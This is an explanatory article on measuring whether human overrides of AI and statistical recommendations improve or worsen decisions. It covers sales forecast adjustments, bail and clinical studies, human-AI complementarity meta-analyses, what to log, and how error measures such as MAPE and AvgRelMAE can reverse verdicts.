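# Measuring whether human overrides of AI recommendations add or subtract value

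## What an override is and how it can help or harm

Many AI and statistical systems make a proposal and let a person make the final decision. A planner sees a sales forecast, a judge sees a risk score for a defendant, a recruiter sees a ranking of applicants, and a programmer sees a command that an AI agent has proposed. The system's output before anyone changes it is the *recommendation*. The person who sees it and may change it is the *reviewer*, and an *override* is the reviewer's change to the recommendation, or rejection of it. Companies and regulators rely on overrides to catch the systems' mistakes. Overrides sometimes do this, but they can also turn a good recommendation into a bad decision, so anyone who runs such a system has reason to find out which happens more often and how much harm the bad overrides do.

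*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) gives an example in which a manager raises the statistical forecast for a product from 600 units to 650, and actual sales are 580.

The *baseline* is the result that would have followed from leaving the recommendation alone, here a forecast 20 units too high. After the manager's change the forecast is 70 units too high. Suppose the company measures its *loss*, the cost it assigns to an error, simply in units. Then the *value added* by the override is the loss under the baseline minus the loss after the override:

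value added = 20 − 70 = −50 units

An override of a numerical forecast is usually called an *adjustment*, and this one was *wrong-sided*, meaning it moved the forecast away from the outcome. A wrong-sided adjustment always lowers accuracy, and an adjustment in the right direction can lower it too if it goes too far. Any figure between 560 and 600 would have been more accurate than the recommendation here, but a manager who cut the forecast to 550 would have had an error of 30 despite moving it in the right direction.

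Units of error are not always the right loss. Fildes and Goodwin studied four companies, and at one of them, a retailer, forecasters might raise a forecast of 500 to 550 because they wanted enough stock to cover all but extreme demand. As predictions of likely sales, their adjustments looked awful. They were really choosing a stock level, and their choices might have looked better under a loss that charges more for an empty shelf than for a spare box. (Nobody at the company had worked out what either one cost.)

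One month is also weak evidence about a manager's judgment. If sales had been 640 units, the same adjustment, made for the same reasons, would have reduced the error from 40 units to 10.

### Why a reviewer might improve on the system

The usual argument for overrides is that the reviewer may have *private information*, meaning relevant facts that the system lacks. In the standard example, from the psychologist Paul Meehl, a formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but an acquaintance knows that the professor has just broken a leg. The broken leg is a strong reason to override the formula because anybody can check it, it almost settles the matter, and it is too rare for the formula's builders to have included it. Similarly, a planner may know about next month's promotion when the forecasting software takes no account of promotions.

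A reviewer who has no more information than the system can also help, by noticing its mistakes. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a symptom checker that Babylon Health supplied to a service within Britain's National Health Service. In 2018, the country's healthcare regulator reported instances in which the checker had failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks. A doctor looking at the same symptoms would not need any other information to reject that output.

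*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, uses notation that is helpful well beyond the courts. The system's prediction is f(X), where X stands for recorded facts such as age and criminal history. The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U stands for relevant facts missing from the record, perhaps an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε stands for noise from the defendant's demeanour, the judge's fatigue and other cues that carry little or no information. An override can help to the extent that it rests on U, but it tends to harm to the extent that it rests on ε, or if g combines the facts in X less well than f does.

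U and ε reach the judge together, so a hunch about someone's manner can feel as solid as evidence of a broken leg. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, cites research in which people who had extra information still misjudged when to override and when to defer. The broken-leg argument therefore establishes that some overrides are right, but not that reviewers can tell which ones.

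### Why a reviewer might make things worse

People are good at explaining random movements. Fildes and Goodwin give the example of people discussing a sales graph. Sales rose two months ago, these people say, because customers were stocking up before a price increase. Customers did not stock up before the previous year's increase because interest rates were high. Fildes and Goodwin also repeat Nassim Taleb's anecdote from December 2003, when the price of US Treasury bonds rose and then fell half an hour later. Bloomberg News attributed both movements to the capture of Saddam Hussein. A statistical forecast comes without an explanation, and people adjust it to fit their own. Effort may make this worse, because forecasters who work hard at their adjustments can come to feel that they have some control over chance swings.

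Fildes and Goodwin attribute the poor performance of upward adjustments mostly to optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing readily encourage. Other incentives discourage overrides that should happen. The EDPS notes that an operator may let a doubtful recommendation stand for fear of the consequences if they override it and the system turns out to have been right.

People can also be inconsistent, weighing the same facts differently from one case to the next. In bail research summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to predict what judges would decide, rather than how defendants would behave. The model did better at reducing crime than the judges themselves. A likely explanation is that it kept the judges' general approach, including its faults, but dropped much of the variation from case to case, some of which was noise.

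Psychologists debated a version of this question long before AI. They compared "clinical" prediction, in which a person combines the facts by judgment, with "statistical" prediction, in which a formula combines what may be the same facts. When Meehl published a book on the subject in 1954, about 20 studies were available, and the formulas generally did as well as the clinicians or better. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes drew on that book and the research it prompted. Linear formulas outperformed clinical intuition at predicting a numerical outcome, such as a student's grade average, from other numbers, and Dawes argued that even formulas with unoptimised weights did so. These findings are a strong reason to doubt that unaided judgment will beat a decent formula on the formula's own data. They are weaker evidence about overrides, because a reviewer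 starts from the formula's answer and may know something that the formula leaves out.

In a laboratory study by Green and Chen, described in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review, participants who saw an algorithm's recommendations made more accurate predictions than participants who did not, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm. Their changes to the recommendations therefore did not improve accuracy. Someone who compared only the two groups of participants would have missed this and called the arrangement a success.

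### The override and the authority to override

An override happens in a particular case. *Override authority* is the standing permission to override AI recommendations, and it has effects even in cases where nobody uses it.

The best-known effect of letting people override an algorithm is that they become more willing to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020), participants earned money for accurate forecasts and chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even by very small amounts, and they performed better as a result. So the authority to override can improve results even if the overrides themselves add no value, provided that people would otherwise use something worse.

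Permission to override a recommendation can have a different effect from the overrides themselves. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people to predict how American high-school students had ranked in a mathematics test. Participants could take a recommendation from a statistical model or from another person, and the experimenters chose recommendations that were almost identical. When the choice was final, participants preferred the model 66% of the time. Letting them adjust the recommendation raised that by 7 percentage points, but the greater use of the model didn't improve accuracy, because the other source was just as accurate. Participants were also less likely to adjust the recommendations with the largest errors than those with smaller ones, and when they did adjust the worst ones, they tended to change them by less. The task was stylised, and the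 participants were mostly students, who got no feedback on their accuracy as they went.

Giving people the authority to override also takes staff time. At the pharmaceutical company that Fildes and Goodwin visited, 17 forecast review meetings a month took up about 80 hours of staff time, including any time spent on forecasts that nobody changed. The authority also affects people outside the organisation. In a recorded discussion from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), the researcher Johann Laux said that people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop. They may do so whether or not the human does any good.

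European law mostly concerns the authority to override. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) stresses that, for high-risk systems, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires not just a human presence but someone able to disregard or override the output. Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must give the job to trained people with sufficient authority. In practice, such authority can be nominal. When England's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied, according to the EDPS. The EDPS sets a stricter test, calling oversight "effective" only if human involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. To meet that test, an organisation needs evidence about results, whereas a job description is enough to show that it has granted override authority.

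### When one of the outcomes is missing

In the sales example, the 580 units sold can be used to score both the manager's forecast and the one the manager rejected, although a shop that runs out of stock knows only how much it sold, not how much customers wanted. Many decisions produce no result that can score both options. If a risk tool favours releasing a defendant and the judge orders detention instead, nobody will see what the defendant would have done at liberty. The result of the option not taken is a *missing outcome*. Hiring has the same problem, since an employer who rejects an applicant the software ranked highly never sees that person's work.

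A judge who releases someone against the tool's advice may well find out that this was a mistake, because the person fails to appear in court or the police arrest them again. If the judge instead detains someone against the tool's advice, the judge doesn't find out whether the detention was needless. A simple tally of known mistakes would therefore include the bad releases but none of the needless detentions.

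Using released defendants with the same recorded facts to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved can give the wrong answer, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain. If judges detain people partly because of U, the facts outside the record, then detained and released defendants differ even when their records match. The private information that might justify an override therefore also makes the comparison unreliable. Researchers have methods for such cases, but they require further assumptions.

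### Why the override rate does not measure value

The override rate is the easiest thing to measure, but a very low rate doesn't prove that reviewers have stopped paying attention. ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI* suggests that a rate consistently below 5%, in work where some disagreement is normal, may indicate rubber-stamping, or may just mean that the AI is very accurate.

Reviewers with the same override rate can have opposite effects on the number of wrong decisions. Suppose two benefits offices each handle 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, and the reviewers in each office override 30 of them, a rate of 3%. In the first office, the system made 30 mistakes and the reviewers corrected all of them, leaving no wrong decisions. In the second, the system made 200 mistakes, and the reviewers caught none of them and overrode 30 correct recommendations, which raised the number of wrong decisions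 to 230. The 200 wrong recommendations that the reviewers accepted are called *missed errors*, and a count of overrides does not include them.

Real cases are harder to interpret. Prison officials in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to rate the risk that inmates will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that officials disagree with the tool only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the inmates it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The officials, who don't see the 18% figure when they use the tool, may be accepting too many of its ratings. But reoffending may be rare enough that an 18% chance is well above average, in which case a high-risk rating is informative even though most inmates who receive it don't reoffend. To fault the officials, we would need to know whether they had any way to identify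 the inmates whose rating was too high.

High override rates are also hard to interpret. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that frequent correction does not necessarily mean desirable oversight, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the numbers. American judges often override risk tools, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only limited evidence on when this improves their decisions.

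An overall override rate can also hide which cases the reviewer examined carefully. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), describes a hiring manager who concentrates on applicants rated green and only glances at those rated red before rejecting them. If that manager turned down many green applicants, the override rate would look healthy even though no red applicant had received a real review.

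Requiring reviewers to make a certain number of overrides would not help either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that case-by-case review degrades into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Reviewers under that pressure could meet a quota without thinking any harder. Even without a quota, some forecasters at the companies Fildes and Goodwin studied seem to have done something similar, adjusting forecasts very slightly as if to show that they were still doing their job.

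## Choosing the comparison and keeping the records

Most studies of people working with AI compare them with people working without it. Green and Chen's experiment showed that this comparison can miss overrides that add nothing or do harm. To measure the value that overrides add or subtract, an organisation also needs a result for the AI alone.

### People alone, AI alone, and people with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people saw an AI's prediction before giving their own answer. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%.

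*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, diagnosed difficult written cases. The AI was GPT-5. An answer counted as right if its top three diagnoses included the correct one.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Gain over people alone (points) | Gain over AI alone (points) |
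|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +17 |
| Kidney diagnoses | 37.2% | 77.1% | 57.5% | +20.3 | −19.6 |

The bird task is the only one of the three in which adding people improved on the AI alone, yet it looks like the least successful when judged by the gain over people alone.

Bentegeac and colleagues fixed the AI's suggestions in advance and recorded each answer before and after the participant saw the suggestion, so they could see where the loss arose. In 178 answers, the participant was wrong at first and the AI was right. Participants corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong. Only 1 of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after the participant saw a wrong suggestion. Most of the loss therefore came from good suggestions that participants didn't take up. (These were tidy written cases, each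 with a single diagnosis, so the trial doesn't establish that the AI alone would do better on a hospital ward.)

Asking for a first answer can produce a misleading baseline, though. Participants in the AI group got only 25.4% of cases right before they saw the suggestion, compared with 37.2% in the group that worked without AI. They may have put less effort into an answer they expected to revise, or the two groups may have differed by chance. The AI's estimated gain is 32 points in the before-and-after comparison, but 20 points in the comparison between the randomly assigned groups.

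Some organisations can't choose automation. If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, the useful comparison is between doctors with the AI and doctors without it. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, measure value this way, and also deduct for the time experts spend on advice that contradicts them. By their measure, a less accurate AI can be the better adviser if it tends to be right where the expert tends to be wrong. A hospital could therefore sensibly pick one model to advise its doctors and a different one to work alone.

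### Experiments that measured all three

A stricter test asks whether people with AI beat both people alone and AI alone. If L is the average loss, a combination passes when

L(people with AI) < the smaller of L(people alone) and L(AI alone)

Researchers call this *complementarity*, as in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), or *synergy*.

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To combine results measured in different units, they expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but they fell short of the better of the two working alone, human or AI, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

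The 0.23 includes experiments in which people outperformed the AI, so it doesn't estimate the harm done by overrides. People working with AI did 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger, and 0.46 better than people alone where people were stronger. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the 0.54 is a fair guide to how much performance was lost by giving people the final say when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This gives an organisation a reason to check early whether its people or the AI perform better, by having each do a sample of cases alone.

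The average loss also depended on which years of studies were included. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone.

Newer research on generative AI again finds a loss. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read studies, and pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Leaving out outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20. The agents may have made mistakes, since the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. A bigger limitation is that only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a result for the AI alone, so nobody can tell from the rest whether people improved on the AI or held it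 back.

Some combinations of humans and AI pass the stricter test. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which students with a language model diagnosed more accurately than either unaided students or the model alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 69 participants played a stock-ordering game in a classroom. When they could change each order that the AI recommended, they averaged 0.534 on a scale based on profit, compared with 0.482 for the AI's orders alone. Some of the improvement came from participants changing orders when the AI had failed to detect a missing shipment. In medicine more widely, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that doctors with AI did not consistently beat AI alone. Results vary so much between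 experiments that a deployer cannot infer its own reviewers' effect from an average.

### Comparing classes of overrides

An average over all overrides can also mix good ones with bad ones, as it does for the British retailer that Fildes and Goodwin studied. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) reports the retailer's mean absolute percentage error, which is the average size of the error as a percentage of actual sales. In the 3,049 cases where staff raised the software's forecast, the error rose from 32% to 65%. In the 2,409 cases where they lowered it, the error fell from 41% to 29%. The adjustments made the forecasts worse overall, but the downward ones improved them, so the overall result would mislead anyone deciding about downward adjustments.

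The software's error was only 19% on the forecasts that staff left alone. Staff were adjusting products that were harder to forecast, so comparing adjusted products with unadjusted ones would have made even the helpful adjustments look harmful. The baseline therefore has to come from the same cases as the overrides.

A simple rule is a useful extra comparison. For the products whose forecasts staff lowered, repeating the previous week's sales would have given an error of 24.5%, a lower error than either the software or the staff achieved. The downward adjustments improved this software's forecasts, but the company might have gained more by replacing the software.

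A class of overrides is useful for policy only if the organisation can recognise it before the outcome is known. Upward adjustments meet this test, but "wrong-sided adjustments" can't be identified until the outcome shows which direction was wrong. If an analyst searches many classes and finds one that looks harmful, the finding needs a test on new cases, because some classes will look harmful by chance.

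### Defining the target first

According to Fildes and Goodwin, 83% of the retailer's upward adjustments were either too large or in the wrong direction. This could justify banning upward adjustments if the staff were trying to forecast sales. But both kinds of error put the adjusted figure above actual sales, so if the staff were really setting stock levels, their figures would have covered sales 83% of the time.

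Whether that is a good rate depends on costs. Inventory theory uses a ratio that Baek and colleagues write as p/(p + h), where p is the profit on a unit sold and h is the cost of holding an unsold one. In the simplest case, this ratio is how often stock should cover demand. If p is five times h, it is 5/6, or 83%. So the adjustments could have been terrible forecasts but reasonable stock levels. They could also have been poor as both, since half of them ended at least 39% above actual sales, and less stock might have covered demand nearly as often.

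The company could not settle this because it had never decided how often it was willing to run out of stock. Asking the staff would not have helped much either. At all four companies, the forecasters Fildes and colleagues interviewed said that accuracy was one of their aims. The retailer's staff called their adjusted figures "forecasts", so colleagues could easily have taken them for estimates of likely sales.

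Clear instructions may not be enough to keep the two jobs separate. In *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024) gave participants, most of them experienced forecasters, 30 weeks of sales figures and asked them to forecast the next week. (The paper's introduction gives 313 participants, but its results table gives 368.) Written and spoken instructions told them to predict only the most likely demand, and they earned more for accuracy. Some also learned the retailer's *service level*, its target for how often stock should cover demand, which had no bearing on what customers would buy. Those who saw a target of 98.5% forecast an average of 105.4% of a benchmark based on past sales, while those who saw a target of 85% averaged 96.6%. Several of the same researchers had found the same effect in an earlier experiment, reported in *A hidden anchor* (Fahimnia,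 Arvan and colleagues).

The obvious remedy is to ask first for the most likely demand and then for the amount to stock, and to score each against its own target. Hiding the service level from whoever estimates demand may also help.

Other kinds of work need the same decision. In the medical studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, AI assistance improved the quality of documentation, but factual error rates stayed at about 26–36%. Removing a false statement from a well-written note might greatly improve patient safety without raising the note's quality score. An organisation that picks its measure after seeing the results can make the same overrides look good or bad.

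### What to record

The table lists what to store for each case and what becomes impossible if a field is missing.

| Field | What to store | Without it, a deployer cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | The AI's exact output, frozen before review | Calculate the baseline, and so any value added |
| Version | The model, its instructions and its settings | Separate a change in the reviewers from a change in the AI |
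| What the reviewer saw | The screen, any explanation or confidence score, and the time | Tell whether the reviewer had information that the AI lacked |
| Change | The new number or decision, or the edited text | Compare overrides by direction, size or content |
| Reason | One choice from a short list, made at the time | Compare overrides based on a known event with those based on a hunch |
| Time spent | Minutes of active review | Set the gains against the staff cost |
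| Final action | What the organisation actually did | Link the outcome to the right decision |
| Outcome | The result, its date and how staff measured it | Score either option |
| Accepted cases | All the same fields | Count missed errors or calculate an override rate |

A reviewer code is also worth keeping, since some reviewers may add value while others subtract it.

Much smaller records can still be useful. Fildes and colleagues had only the software's forecast, the final forecast and actual sales for about 66,000 cases, but that was enough to measure how much value adjustments added, by direction and size. They had no record of how reliable the forecasters' information was, so they used the size of each adjustment as a stand-in, assuming that people make big changes only when they are sure. They also found that forecasters gave too little weight to their latest error, but couldn't tell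 why, because it wasn't always clear when a forecast had been made and the forecasters may not have seen that error yet. Recording the time of each forecast would have helped to distinguish mistakes in judgment from delays in the data.

The records should include how each recommendation was displayed, because the display can change the reviewer's decision. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that the format of a language model's advice strongly affected physicians' diagnoses. If a software update changes the layout and nobody records it, an analyst may credit the reviewers with an improvement that the new layout caused.

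Companies seem to find the reason for an override the hardest field to record. In the survey that Fildes and Goodwin report, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. A short list of options makes the reasons countable, and it might include a known event missing from the data, an error in the data, a policy the AI doesn't follow, an instruction from a manager, and a sense that the output looks wrong. Without that last option, people with a hunch will have to pick a better-sounding reason. They also need to choose before they know the outcome, or they may fit the reason to the result.

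Logging systems often skip cases where people accept the recommendation, because nothing seems to have happened. At the three manufacturers, the forecasts that staff left alone had a mean error of 60.5%, compared with 37.5% for simply repeating the previous month's sales. The median error was lower for the forecasts, so the high mean came from a small number of very bad forecasts that staff should have changed, and a log of adjustments alone would have missed them all.

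### What counts as an override

When the AI recommends a number, any difference between the frozen recommendation and the final figure is an override, and the record should include its direction and size. Organisations may want to exclude rounding and other tiny changes from the override rate, since a change from 603 to 600 is weak evidence about anyone's judgment. They should set the cutoff for tiny changes in advance, and still include those changes when totalling value and staff time.

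Overrides of a yes/no decision are easy to identify if the AI recommends yes or no. Many tools give only a score, so someone must first write down which scores mean yes. A reviewer who asks for more information has neither accepted nor overridden the recommendation, so "deferred" needs its own code, along with a record of any loss the delay caused. With more than two options, a log that stores only "accepted" or "rejected" doesn't show which option the reviewer chose. As *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* observes, a person working with an AI may settle on an answer that neither proposed at first.

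Drafts are harder, because people edit nearly all of them. Counting changed words is a poor way to measure these edits, because deleting "not" from a discharge letter could endanger a patient, while a complete restyling could leave the meaning unchanged. For text, it is better to count changes to facts, commitments or instructions. For code, it is better to count changes in what the program does, which tests can partly detect. Each partial edit needs a separate entry, since a reviewer might fix one function and break another. Edits can also depend on one another, so the organisation should score the whole original against the whole final version as well, ideally with judges who don't know which is which. If a reviewer asks the AI to try again until it produces something acceptable, the baseline is still the first draft.

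A person can override an agent by blocking a command, editing it, stopping the agent partway through or undoing what it did. The effect may appear only at the end of the task, since a blocked agent can look for another route. A single instruction can also change many later actions. In another version of the ordering game, Baek and colleagues let the AI place the orders while participants could give it guidance every four periods. The average score was 0.464, well below the 0.534 that participants achieved when they could change each order. Treating every order after a piece of guidance as a separate override would count one decision many times. The unit should therefore be the intervention, and the loss should cover the whole task. Where a safe copy of the environment exists, the deployer can estimate the baseline by running the agent again from the same point without the intervention. Actions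 that an agent takes under a standing approval need a separate code, because nobody reviewed them.

Some overrides would be logged as acceptances. A planner may accept a forecast and then phone the warehouse to order more, or a clerk may alter the inputs until the AI recommends what the clerk wanted. Fildes and colleagues asked forecasters about one version of this problem, and the forecasters said that senior managers did not change the final forecasts afterwards. A deployer can check more directly by comparing the logged decision with orders, payments or other records of what happened, and by keeping a history of changes to the inputs.

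## Scoring overrides when the outcome becomes known

Once the outcome is known, an analyst can calculate the value that an override added. Many companies that forecast sales calculate this for every step of the process and call it *forecast value added* (FVA). Gilliland (2013) defines FVA as the change in a measure of forecasting performance attributable to a particular step or participant.

### Forecast value added

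Forecast value added (FVA) starts from a *naive forecast*, usually a repeat of the last period's sales. This costs almost nothing to produce, so software and staff that can't forecast more accurately are hard to justify. The analyst scores the naive forecast, the software's forecast and each later human revision against the same outcome, then calculates how much each step reduced the error.

In the earlier example, the manager raised a forecast from 600 units to 650, and actual sales were 580. Suppose the previous month's sales were 540, and a sales meeting later cut the manager's figure to 620.

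| Step | Forecast | Error | Value added by this step | Value added since the software's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | 540 | 40 | – | – |
| Software | 600 | 20 | +20 | – |
| Manager | 650 | 70 | −50 | −50 |
| Sales meeting | 620 | 40 | +30 | −20 |

The meeting gained its 30 units by undoing part of the manager's change. Together, the two human steps lost 20 units and left the company with a forecast no better than the naive one. An organisation should therefore score the human steps together as well as one at a time.

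Companies average the scores over many products and months, most often using the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE). In Gilliland's sample report, the naive forecast has a MAPE of 50%, the software's forecast 40% and the final forecast 42%, so the software cut the error by 10 percentage points and the overrides added 2 back. These averages can hide large differences between products. At the consumer goods company Newell Rubbermaid, Gilliland writes, the software beat the naive forecast by 5 points on average, but a chart of individual products showed many on which it did considerably worse, and those are where a reviewer has the most room to help.

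### When the forecast changes the outcome

FVA assumes that the outcome would have been the same whichever forecast the company had used. That is reasonable for a weather forecast, but a sales forecast determines how much stock the company orders, which limits how much it can sell.

Suppose the software forecasts demand of 100 units, a planner cuts the forecast to 80, and the company stocks exactly 80. Customers want 100, but the company can sell only 80. The override removes 20 units of error if the forecasts are scored against sales, but adds 20 units of error if they are scored against demand, which the software predicted exactly. The override also loses the company 20 sales.

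The mistake favours downward adjustments. A planner who cuts a forecast too far may cause a shortage that makes the cut look right, while raising it too far leaves visible unsold stock. Spare stock reduces the problem because a small cut then won't empty the shelves.

Companies that record customer orders even when they can't fill them can avoid most of this by scoring forecasts against orders rather than sales. A shop usually can't do that, but it can mark the periods in which it ran out of stock. Deleting those periods creates a new bias, because shops tend to run out when demand is high, which is when upward adjustments help most. It is safer to report the results with and without those periods, or to estimate the lost sales and see whether the conclusion changes.

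Shortages can also make the naive forecast look better than it normally would. *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added* (Doherty, 2024) gives the example of shops that limit purchases of a scarce item during a pandemic. Sales then stay artificially steady, so the naive forecast, which repeats the last figure, is very accurate.

Outside retail, acting on an override can instead make it look wrong. For example, a nurse who raises a patient's predicted risk of returning to hospital may prompt extra care that prevents the return. Comparing a prediction with the outcome is a poor way to score it when people act on the prediction to change the outcome.

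### Four ways to average the errors

Even with a trustworthy outcome, the choice of error measure can reverse the result. Let y be the actual figure, f the forecast and e the absolute error, so that e = |y − f|. Two common measures divide each error by the actual figure:

MAPE = mean of (100 × e / y)

MdAPE = median of (100 × e / y)

MdAPE stands for median absolute percentage error. Neither measure works when actual sales are zero.

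The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) avoids dividing by the actual figure. It divides each error by Nᵢ, the naive forecast's average absolute error for the same product i:

MASE = mean of (e / Nᵢ)

The fourth measure, the average relative mean absolute error (AvgRelMAE), compares the adjusted forecasts directly with the software's. For each product, let rᵢ be the average absolute error of the adjusted forecasts divided by the average absolute error of the software's forecasts for the same months, and let nᵢ be the number of forecasts. Then, for m products:

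AvgRelMAE = exp[(n₁ ln r₁ + … + nₘ ln rₘ) / (n₁ + … + nₘ)]

This is a weighted geometric mean of the ratios. A result of 0.90 means that adjustments cut the error by 10% on average, and a result above 1 means that they increased it.

Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, proposed AvgRelMAE because they thought the other measures unsuitable for judging adjustments. They illustrate the trouble with MAPE using an example from Kolassa and Schütz. Suppose a product's sales are spread evenly between 10 and 50. The forecast with the smallest average error in units is 30, the middle of the range, but a forecast of 22 has a better MAPE:

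| Forecast | Average error in units | MAPE |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10.0 | 44.1% |
| 22 | 11.6 | 38.2% |

A forecast of 30 is off by 20 units whether sales are 10 or 50, but the percentage error is 200% in the first case and 40% in the second. A forecaster can therefore improve the MAPE by shifting forecasts towards the low outcomes. If the software forecast 22 and a manager raised it to 30, the adjustment would reduce the average error by 1.6 units but worsen the MAPE by about 6 percentage points.

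This is why percentage errors generally understate the value of upward adjustments. An upward adjustment adds the most error when sales turn out low, and dividing by a low figure makes that error look larger. It removes the most error when sales turn out high, and dividing by a high figure makes the improvement look smaller. Both effects are reversed for downward adjustments.

MdAPE is less sensitive to extreme percentages, but because it is a median, it doesn't change if the errors above it get much bigger. A manager who made most forecasts slightly better and a few of them disastrous could therefore have an excellent MdAPE.

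MASE can mislead because it takes an ordinary average of ratios. If a forecaster halves the naive forecast's error on one product and doubles it on another, the ratios are 0.5 and 2. Their ordinary average is 1.25, so the forecaster appears to have done worse than the naive forecast. Their geometric mean is 1, because the halving and the doubling cancel out.

### One set of adjustments, opposite verdicts

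Davydenko and Fildes tested the measures on records from a European maker of household and personal care products, one of the four companies in the study of managers' adjustments. The records covered 412 products between March 2004 and July 2007. Staff had adjusted 4,779 of the software's 6,882 monthly forecasts, 3,394 upwards and 1,385 downwards. The table shows each measure for the software's forecasts and then for the adjusted ones.

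| Measure | All adjustments | Upward | Downward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 47.9% → 56.9% | 38.9% → 61.5% | 70.5% → 45.1% |
| MdAPE | 25.0% → 20.0% | 25.5% → 20.7% | 23.9% → 17.3% |
| MASE | 0.96 → 0.90 | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.95 → 0.70 |
| AvgRelMAE | 1.00 → 0.90 | 1.00 → 0.96 | 1.00 → 0.71 |

The adjustments made the forecasts much less accurate as measured by MAPE, but they reduced error by 10% on average as measured by AvgRelMAE. Upward adjustments reduced it by 4% and downward ones by 29%. A manager who saw only the MAPE result might have banned upward adjustments, even though they slightly improved accuracy on average.

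A few extreme percentage errors account for much of the difference. When Davydenko and Fildes left out the most extreme 2%, the overall MAPE rose only from 34.5% to 37.2%. But the trimmed MAPE for upward adjustments still rose from 31.0% to 40.6%, so removing outliers doesn't remove the bias against these adjustments.

Here too, the result depends on how the ratios are averaged. *Measuring the Accuracy of Judgmental Adjustments to SKU-level Demand Forecasts* (Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas, 2010), an earlier version of the research, divided the errors by the software's average error instead of the naive forecast's. The arithmetic mean of the ratios was 1.02, meaning that adjustments made the forecasts slightly worse, while the geometric mean was 0.90, which indicates an improvement.

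Downward adjustments did better than upward ones at this company on every measure, so the finding doesn't depend on MAPE, although MAPE exaggerates the gap. At the British retailer, MAPE doubled when staff raised forecasts. Some of that increase probably also comes from the measure, but the measure can't explain why so many of the raised forecasts ended up above actual sales.

AvgRelMAE does not weight products by their importance. Suppose adjustments cut the average error on one product from 10 units to 5, and raise it on another from 1,000 units to 2,000. With equal numbers of forecasts, AvgRelMAE is exactly 1, which indicates no overall change, although the total error has nearly doubled. The measure is useful for checking whether adjustments typically improve a product's forecasts. To work out what adjustments cost, a company needs to give more weight to the products on which errors are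 expensive.

### Accuracy and money

Doherty's main complaint is that FVA treats accuracy as an end in itself, when a company should care about the money its errors cost. A department's adjustments might improve accuracy and still lose money, or reduce accuracy without noticeably affecting profit. Doherty would rather have companies forecast a range of possible outcomes and choose the decision with the best expected return.

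When the critique appeared, Doherty was head of communication at Lokad, which sells software for making supply-chain decisions in this way, so the argument favours its products. (Gilliland, one of FVA's best-known advocates, was marketing forecasting software for SAS when the 2013 article appeared.) The argument is still good. Suppose a supplier sells only in pallets of 100. Forecasts of 130 and 170 both lead to an order of two pallets, so a manager who spends an hour changing the forecast from one to the other achieves nothing, even if the new forecast is more accurate. Lokad's chief executive, Joannes Vermorel, made a similar point in a debate that Lokad hosted, and added that the most accurate forecast for products that rarely sell is often zero. A shop that acted on that forecast would never stock them.

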